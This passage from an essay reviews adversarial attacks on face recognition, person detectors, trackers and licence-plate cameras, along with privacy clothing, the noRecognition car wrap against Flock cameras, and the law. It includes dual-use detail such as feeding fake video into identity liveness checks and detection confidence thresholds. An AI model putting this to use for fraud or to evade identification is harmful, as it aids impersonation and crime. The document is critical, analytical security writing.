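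They bought other people's identity details and high-definition photographs on the black market. They used an app to turn the photographs into videos in which the faces nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. They then sent the platform a video in place of the phone's live camera feed, and the platform accepted it as a person in front of the camera.

Their goal was to impersonate someone to a system that compares one face with one claimed identity. Nothing in the published account suggests that they knew the network's architecture or parameters, but they did know what movements the liveness check expected. They controlled every pixel that the system received, which made them far more capable than someone wearing glasses. An attacker would need this access to make the faint changes used in early laboratory work, but they had no use for such changes because a convincing video of the right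 face was enough.

Later accounts overstated how much the pair earned. Prosecutors valued the fake invoices at 500 million yuan, about $76 million, which is not what the pair earned. AVID (2023), a public database of AI failures, records that they "fraudulently" collected $77 million, and Raff and colleagues repeat the claim. AVID also files the case under "Adversarial Example". The label fits if it covers any input made to deceive a model, but the case is not evidence that criminals compute patterns.

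Stronger checks for masks or paper in front of the lens would not have stopped this fraud, because the video never passed through the lens. Raff and colleagues suggest that the tax office could have registered users in person and issued each a cryptographic key, which would have made the face check less important.

MITRE's catalogue includes tests as well as criminal attacks. In one test, described in PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, MITRE's own team attacked a commercial face identification service to make it return a chosen wrong identity. The team combined ordinary intrusion techniques, such as finding valid accounts, with adversarial machine learning methods and a physical object. This is much closer to the work on printed glasses, but it only demonstrates what a skilled team could do and isn't evidence that attackers have done the same.

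In December 2025, SecurityBrief reported a newer entry, in which testers at iProov, a company that sells identity checks, replaced a camera's picture with a face-swapped video. Like the Shanghai pair, the testers wanted to pass as somebody else and controlled the video feed. iProov's chief scientist said attacks on identity checks had multiplied over the previous year because cheap AI tools had become widely available. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, although the Shanghai case supports his view of how such attacks work.

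### From missed frames to missed people

Even a realistic attacker may get less from a pattern than its published success rate suggests. The T-shirt of Xu and colleagues hid its wearer from a detector in 57% of video frames. If one detection is enough to trigger an alarm, and each frame is an independent trial, the chance of getting through ten frames is

0.57¹⁰ ≈ 0.0036, or about 0.4%

Real frames are not independent, because at 25 frames a second a person barely moves between one frame and the next, and the folds, the light and the angle to the camera stay almost the same. The shirt also worked best from the front, so its successes probably came in runs while the wearer faced the camera. If the detector has a 90% chance of missing the wearer again after each miss, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.57 × 0.9⁹, or about 22%. In the extreme case where all ten frames have the same result,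 it is 57%.

Correlation does not always help the wearer. Some systems ignore isolated detections to avoid false alarms, and the corridor test of the cloth face mask counted a person as identified only after the system recognized them in seven of ten frames. The table gives the chance that the wearer of the T-shirt avoids an alarm over ten frames under each of three rules.

| What triggers the alarm | Frames independent | All ten frames alike |
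|---|---|---|
| Any one detection | 0.4% | 57% |
| Three detections in a row | 63% | 57% |
| Seven detections out of ten | 92% | 57% |

The wearer benefits from consecutive misses under the strictest rule, but from scattered misses under the most lenient, because these keep the detector from accumulating enough evidence. The same shirt can look almost useless or very effective, depending on a setting that its designers never tested. Time also matters, since three detections in a row would be practically certain over ten seconds of independent frames.

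### Attacks on tracking

Many surveillance systems add a tracker, which links the detector's boxes across frames so that each person keeps the same number. A typical tracker predicts where a person will be next, then matches that prediction to the nearest or most similar-looking new box. If the detector misses someone for a few frames, the tracker can keep that person's number and reassign it when a box reappears. A shirt that hides its wearer from the detector in half the frames may therefore leave no lasting gap in the track.

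Tracking also gives an attacker new goals. If two people cross paths while one is briefly undetected, the tracker may give that person's number to the other. An operator following the number then watches the wrong person. The software still detects both people, so a test that counts missed people records no failure. A mistake that begins in a few frames can last for the rest of the recording. An attacker can also create false boxes that distract operators or start tracks for people who do not exist.

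*Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) lists several attacks of this kind. Most of those before PapMOT (2024) altered video files, while PapMOT used printed patches to interfere with the matching step. There are still fewer of these attacks than attacks on detectors, although Dela Cruz and colleagues consider them closer to the harm that matters in surveillance.

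Their survey, published in April 2026, compares attacks along four dimensions. Persistence concerns whether the system evaluates single frames or combines evidence over time. The sensor may be an ordinary camera, a thermal camera or both. The carrier is the object that bears the pattern, such as a board, a shirt or a heated garment. The operational objective is the failure the attacker wants, such as a missed person, a false alarm or a switched identity.

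Under this scheme, the T-shirt of Xu and colleagues is a wearable carrier that causes missed detections in single frames from an ordinary camera. Its 57% success rate is little evidence of how it would perform at a site that tracks people or has thermal cameras. The heat-activated clothes described earlier are meant to fool both ordinary and thermal cameras, but they would still need to be tested against a tracker.

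Dela Cruz and colleagues also arrange tests into five stages: digital tests on one model, short-range physical tests, changes of camera and distance, tracking over time, and combined sensors with patterns that the wearer can activate. Few papers cover all five. The survey identifies what researchers should test, but it gives no success rates for the tracking and camera studies it cites, so readers cannot tell from it how effective an attack would remain at each stage.

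### Changing the light, the camera and the distance

The best numbers on what happens when conditions change come from road signs. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, wanted a test that was larger than a few printed stickers and more realistic than pasting a square onto a picture. They took 14,651 signs from photographs of streets around the world and worked out how each sign was tilted and lit. Their software then draws any patch onto the sign to match. It adjusts every pixel value P of the patch to

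αP + β

where α sets the contrast and β the brightness, both estimated from the sign itself. To check the method, the researchers photographed 11 signs in four scenes with different lighting, each time with and without a real patch, and compared the real patches with the drawn ones.

The attacker in these tests has white-box access and designs one patch for each type of sign. An attack succeeds if the detector finds a sign without the patch, but misses or misclassifies it with the patch. For comparison, the researchers ran the same attacks in the way that earlier papers often had, on a clean drawing of a sign pasted into a street scene. These are the success rates on signs sorted into 11 shapes and sizes:

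| Patch | Faster R-CNN, drawn signs | Faster R-CNN, photographed signs | DINO, drawn signs | DINO, photographed signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | 73.1% | 39.2% | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 88.3% | 56.1% | 72.6% | 38.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 99.6% | 82.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |

With the smallest patch, moving from drawings to photographs roughly halved the success rate. Applying the same reduction to all the older results would not correct them, because the types of sign that were easiest to attack as drawings were often not the easiest in photographs. Lighting accounted for much of the difference between drawings and photographs. Leaving out the lighting adjustment raised the success rate by 14 percentage points on Faster R-CNN and 23 on YOLOF, the third detector tested.

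Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches are less dangerous than researchers had believed, and give a success rate below 28% for undefended detectors. But their own results for the smallest patch range from 28.0% to 39.2%, and the largest patches succeeded more than 80% of the time. The largest patches cover about as much of the sign as the stickers used by Eykholt and colleagues, so the benchmark weakens claims about small patches much more than it weakens the earlier stop-sign results.

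Adversarial training cut the smallest patch's success rate against Faster R-CNN from 39.2% to 5.1%, but the trained detector still failed on 53.6% of signs with the largest patch. DINO appeared to do even better after training, but it missed fewer signs with small patches (1.1%) than without them (6.1%). The researchers suspected that it had overfitted to the patches used in training, and called for further work before anyone relied on the result.

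REAP covers many streets and lighting conditions, but its patches are never printed or photographed with a second camera. Cameras differ in how they balance colours, sharpen edges and compress the picture, so a pattern designed for one camera may look different to the detector through another. Dela Cruz and colleagues cite 2024 studies on changes of camera and distance, and argue that success with one camera at one distance cannot support a strong claim about real use. Likewise, testing a defence with one camera does not show that it works with another.

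## People who wear such patterns for privacy, 2010 to 2026

In a threat model, "adversary" and "attacker" mean anyone who tries to make a system fail, whatever their motive. A person who wears a printed shirt to mislead a recognition system may be a burglar or someone who doesn't want a company to log their walk to a clinic.

For someone who wears a pattern for privacy, such as a person walking to a clinic, the camera's operator is the adversary and the shirt is the defence. The operator wants to track people and can study any published pattern, retrain the software, change its detection threshold, add a thermal camera or keep the video to analyse later. The printed pattern cannot change in response, so the buyer needs a garment that withstands an adaptive attacker. This is a much harder test than most laboratory garments have faced.

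### Make-up, false faces and giraffes

Artists worked on the problem before most computer scientists did. Adam Harvey, a New York web designer, started CV Dazzle in 2010 as a master's student at New York University, Good Morning America reported. The name refers to the zigzag "dazzle" paint on First World War warships. Harvey used make-up and hair to break up the pattern of light and dark areas that face detectors of the time used to find faces. The looks worked against particular software, which has since changed. Harvey now warns that they no longer work, according to Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock*.

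Isao Echizen's group at Japan's National Institute of Informatics designed PrivacyVisor for the same purpose. The first version was a pair of goggles with small near-infrared lamps around the eyes and nose. A later version needed no battery and used lenses that reflect and absorb light.

Other designs were meant to give recognition software false data. Harvey showed HyperFace, which his website AH Projects describes as a "false-face" camouflage pattern, at the Sundance Film Festival in 2017. The Kernel's *The rise of the anti facial recognition movement* (2014) covered Leo Selvaggio's mask of his own face. He wanted many people in different places to wear it, so that records of his movements would be worthless. Kate Rose printed clothes with imitation licence plates, one of which spells out the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution. Tom's Guide's *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers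 with Fashion* explained that plate readers are supposed to read the clothes as though they were cars.

The clothing brands that followed mostly aim to make software mislabel the wearer. Rachele Didero patented a method with the Politecnico di Milano and, with Federica Busani, developed it into the Italian brand Cap_able. Assodigitale reports that Cap_able's clothes are meant to make software detect a dog, a zebra or a giraffe. Srugim's *השיטה שהופכת אנשים ל"בלתי נראים" למצלמות מעקב*, an Israeli news article, says the clothes of Cap_able and another brand, Urban Privacy, may lead software to classify people as animals or objects.

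| Project | Wrong output it aims for | What the system may still record |
|---|---|---|
| CV Dazzle, PrivacyVisor | No face | A person, with their clothes and route |
| HyperFace | Faces where there are none | The wearer's real face, among the false ones |
| Selvaggio's mask | Selvaggio's identity | A person of the wearer's height and build |
| Rose's clothes | Licence plates where there are none | The wearer's face, and the real plate on their car |
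| Cap_able, Urban Privacy | An animal or object | The wearer's face, if a face detector runs separately |

How useful HyperFace is depends on the wearer's goal. If the fabric adds ten false faces to a picture and the software checks every face against a watch list, the software runs eleven searches, including one for the wearer. The false faces help only if the software limits how many faces it checks, or if staff get so many false alerts that they stop looking. Rose's clothes have the same weakness, because they fill a database with junk but don't hide anyone. Barreno and colleagues would have called filling the database this way an availability attack.

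People who wear Selvaggio's mask impersonate him with his consent. The mask covers the whole face, so its effect depends much less on which recognition software is running, but it is the hardest of these products to wear without attracting attention.

### A wrapped Toyota and a licence-plate camera

Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional from Kansas City, unveiled a project called noRecognition at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas on 7 August 2026. With help from the YouTube channel Donut Media, he covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns and had it driven past a camera made by Flock Safety, whose cameras read licence plates and record other details of passing vehicles for the police. Swearingen told the news site TechCrunch, "We proved it was effective," in an interview that TechSpot summarised.

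The wrap does not stop the camera from filming. It is meant to stop the detector from finding a car in the film, so that the software creates no record that the police could search. Swearingen trained a model that paints patterns, tries them on detection software and learns from the failures. He counts 31.7 million digital tests on eleven detection models, according to Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?*

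News reports said that Swearingen had beaten all eleven. This is true only if he may use a different pattern for each. He told Fast Company, "I have beat every model I have tested," but added that a pattern that defeats one model often fails on several others, and that he is still looking for a pattern that works on many. Academic researchers had the same problem getting their printed T-shirts to work across models.

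The project's own figures are more modest than the headlines. Assodigitale notes that they come from digital tests that simulated printing and filming and gave the pattern generator full access to the models. One of the eleven models was a detector extracted by the project from an installed camera. In the best result against it, the detector missed 148 of 240 cases (61.7%). Paganini (2026), in *Project noRecognition*, called the results promising but saw significant gaps between simulation and real use. The printed T-shirt of Xu and colleagues had a similar gap.

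A search this large can also overstate how well its best pattern works. A pattern that evades a detector half the time has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of evading it at least 148 times in 240 independent tries, but among a million such patterns, about 200 would do so by luck. Testing the chosen pattern on images not used in the search would show how much of the 61.7% is luck.

Swearingen says that he extracted the detector from a camera in use, which suggests that white-box access to a commercial camera's software is a realistic assumption. The operator of a surveillance network has to leave cameras on poles in public places, and so can't rely on keeping their software secret.

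### What the video showed

The reports from August left out an important condition. Cluley (2026), in *An "invisible" car?*, wrote that the camera recorded the Yaris while its detection software logged nothing, and that the pattern covered the bodywork but not the number plate. Swearingen had mentioned only that the wheels were a challenge. In September, Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) described Donut Media's video of the tests:

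| Car | Result |
|---|---|
| No wrap | The camera was more than 90% confident that it saw a vehicle |
| Body wrapped | The camera still detected the car, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect |
| Body and windows wrapped | The camera did not trigger |

With the windows covered, the driver could no longer see out. Carscoops said the body wrap failed because the camera also used other cues, such as the wheels and the car's heat. The hiding attack worked on one car and one camera, after the testers had covered nearly everything they could. It has no published success rate.

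According to Swearingen, a Flock camera doesn't save a photograph if the software's confidence score for a car is below 75%. If so, the wrap only had to bring the score down from just over 90% to below 75%. Flock could respond by lowering the cut-off, without retraining anything. A cut-off of 60% would catch a wrapped car that scores 70%, but the cameras would also save more photographs of things that are not cars.

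In August, Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* pointed out that nobody had published an independent audit or the camera's raw logs. The video shows more of the test, but Donut Media made it with noRecognition, so it is not an independent check. TechSpot, Cluley and Carscoops quote no reply from Flock. That month the company also did not immediately answer questions about police misuse of its data, according to Mother Jones' *Flock execs are taking credit for catching bad cops now* (2026).

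Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns private so that camera companies cannot train their software on them. This is sensible if he expects an adaptive opponent, but nobody outside the project can test the patterns. Secrecy also does not protect against every kind of retraining. Li and colleagues trained detectors on patches and faint changes, and these detectors then resisted clothes whose patterns were not in the training data.

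The limited clothing range includes a T-shirt, a sweatshirt and a neck gaiter, 50 of each, with a separate pattern for each buyer. Auto.cz's *Jde zmást dopravní kamery legálně?* reported that a crowdfunding campaign with a goal of $5,000 had raised nearly $80,000. However, the successful test used a wrapped Yaris, which is poor evidence about a T-shirt. Cloth folds, a shirt covers a much smaller share of its wearer than the wrap did of the car, and the software has to detect a different kind of object.

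### Defeating a sensor or a model

A printed pattern attacks the model, causing the software to misinterpret a picture that the sensor captured correctly. Other privacy products attack the sensor, so that the picture lacks information the software needs.

Zenni, an online spectacles retailer, sells lenses with a coating that blocks near-infrared light. In a test by the news site 404 Media, the lenses stopped a phone from unlocking by face, because the phone lights the face with infrared and has to detect the eyes in that light. Ordinary daylight photographs remained searchable with face recognition software, because the lenses let visible light through and a normal camera captures the wearer's eyes clearly.

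The same problem affects sprays that make licence plates reflect infrared. Motor1's *Woman Notices Flock Cameras. Then She Does Something Drastic* reports that a camera's infrared flash may be too weak for the reflection to hide the plate's characters, and that headlights, streetlights or sunlight can also spoil the effect.

| | Attack on the sensor | Attack on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Infrared-blocking lenses | Printed clothes, wrapped car |
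| What the camera stores | A picture with something missing | A complete picture |
| Change that defeats it | A camera that uses other light | New software or a different cut-off |
| Can later software undo it? | Not from that picture alone | Yes |

A pattern worn for privacy has to defeat both the software running that day and any later software used on the recording. A protester who fools a street camera still leaves a clear video of themselves on a server. If the operator keeps the video for a year, they can search it with any detector released in that time. An intruder who fools a door camera doesn't have this problem, because they are already inside the building when the software is updated.

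An opaque covering hides what is beneath it from cameras that rely on wavelengths it blocks. 404 Media's *The State of Anti-Surveillance Design* suggests that people might already have the most effective gear for avoiding surveillance in their wardrobes. The covering still has to hide enough of the face. In the corridor test by Zolfi and colleagues, the system recognised people in disposable masks about half the time because it could use the eyes and forehead.

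### Reasons to wear them

The strongest argument for these products is that people in public places have no other way to opt out. A camera on a pole records everyone who passes, whether or not they consent. Brown (2026), in *Flock cameras are getting mobbed*, puts Flock's network at 120,000 cameras across the United States, collecting tens of billions of data points a month. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, rejects the idea that people must choose between safety and privacy.

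The fear of misuse has a basis in fact. Mother Jones reports that dozens of police officers have lost their jobs or faced criminal charges after being accused of using the system to stalk people. Mistakes also do harm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a Tennessee grandmother who spent nearly six months in jail after face recognition wrongly linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Swearingen says he began his project after feeling uneasy about being tracked at a protest.

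Some buyers want people to notice their clothing as a protest, and it serves that purpose even if every camera detects the wearer. Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, quotes a critic named Bell, who says that none of these products are "tried and tested" but that such fashion is still "a visible sign of resistance".

### Reasons not to rely on them

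Schneier, a security expert, worries that the clothes are mostly security theatre, which makes people feel safer without protecting them. He sees no reason to trust them without serious testing, and even a tested garment may stop working when the recognition software changes. The wearer would get no warning, because they cannot see what the camera logged, whereas a spammer can check whether a message arrived. Someone who trusts a patterned hoodie may go to a protest they would otherwise have avoided.

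Partial success also protects the wearer less than it seems to. Suppose a garment evades 61.7% of cameras, taking noRecognition's digital figure at face value, and its wearer walks past ten. On average, about four will detect the wearer, which may be enough to reconstruct the route. If the cameras fail independently, the chance of passing all ten undetected is below 1%.

A garment that reduces sightings can still help somebody who only wants to leave fewer records. But an unusual pattern makes the remaining sightings easier to connect. Centrum.cz notes that Flock's software records a vehicle's distinguishing features, including damage and modifications. Wrapping a common grey Yaris in a unique pattern makes it easy for any witness to describe, and the same applies to a person wearing a hoodie with a pattern that nobody else owns.

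Wider use would reduce this problem, because a pattern that thousands of people wear doesn't single out any one wearer. Security Informed, a security trade publication, argues that such clothing would have to become popular to make any real difference. But mass use would give camera companies many examples to train their recognition systems on, so the pattern would probably stop working sooner.

A city may change its camera software for reasons unrelated to clothes. At least 56 American municipalities cancelled or rejected Flock contracts or switched off their cameras in the first eight months of 2026, according to a count by campaigners cited in Mother Jones. Many of them are turning to competitors such as Axon and Motorola. A pattern that misleads Flock's detector may never have been tested on theirs.

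Srugim and Auto.cz both raise the objection that offenders could use the same patterns. But a conspicuous car wrap suits few crimes. A getaway driver wants a car that witnesses forget, and false plates on a common model work better for that. The objection is stronger for clothes worn at an unattended site, where the alarm depends entirely on a detector and there is no guard to notice a strange shirt.

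Opponents of surveillance also use simpler methods. Brown describes people who sawed down Flock cameras or threw paint on them, and a man in Florida who sits in a lawn chair and blocks a camera's view with cardboard on a pole. The cardboard works against every model and hides everyone behind it, but only while he sits there. Destroying a camera is a crime, which is one reason a lawful garment appeals to people.

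### What the law allows

Laws on face coverings mostly concern hiding from people. France's law of 11 October 2010 forbids wearing clothing intended to conceal the face in public spaces, with exceptions that include health, work, sport and festivals. In England and Wales, section 60AA of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 lets police require people to remove items worn wholly or mainly to conceal their identity, in areas where an inspector or more senior officer has authorised its use. Selvaggio's mask would fall within the French ban unless an exception applied. A printed T-shirt leaves the face uncovered, and infrared-blocking lenses hide nothing that a police officer could see.

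Cars face stricter rules. Drivers may not obscure a number plate, which is why Swearingen left the plate on the Yaris uncovered. Cluley leaves open whether a wrap designed to fool cameras might itself become an offence. According to Centrum.cz, Czech law doesn't directly ban such wraps, but the owner must register a change of colour within ten days, and the front side windows must let through at least 70% of light. The Yaris needed those windows covered to escape detection, which would break the Czech rule on windows.

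Legislators can also restrict the cameras' operators, which protects people whatever they wear. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using face recognition or other biometrics to identify people live in public spaces, with listed exceptions. The ban does not cover searches of recorded video. In epicenter.works' *Global statement*, 180 experts go further and call on police, other authorities and companies to stop all face recognition surveillance of publicly accessible spaces.
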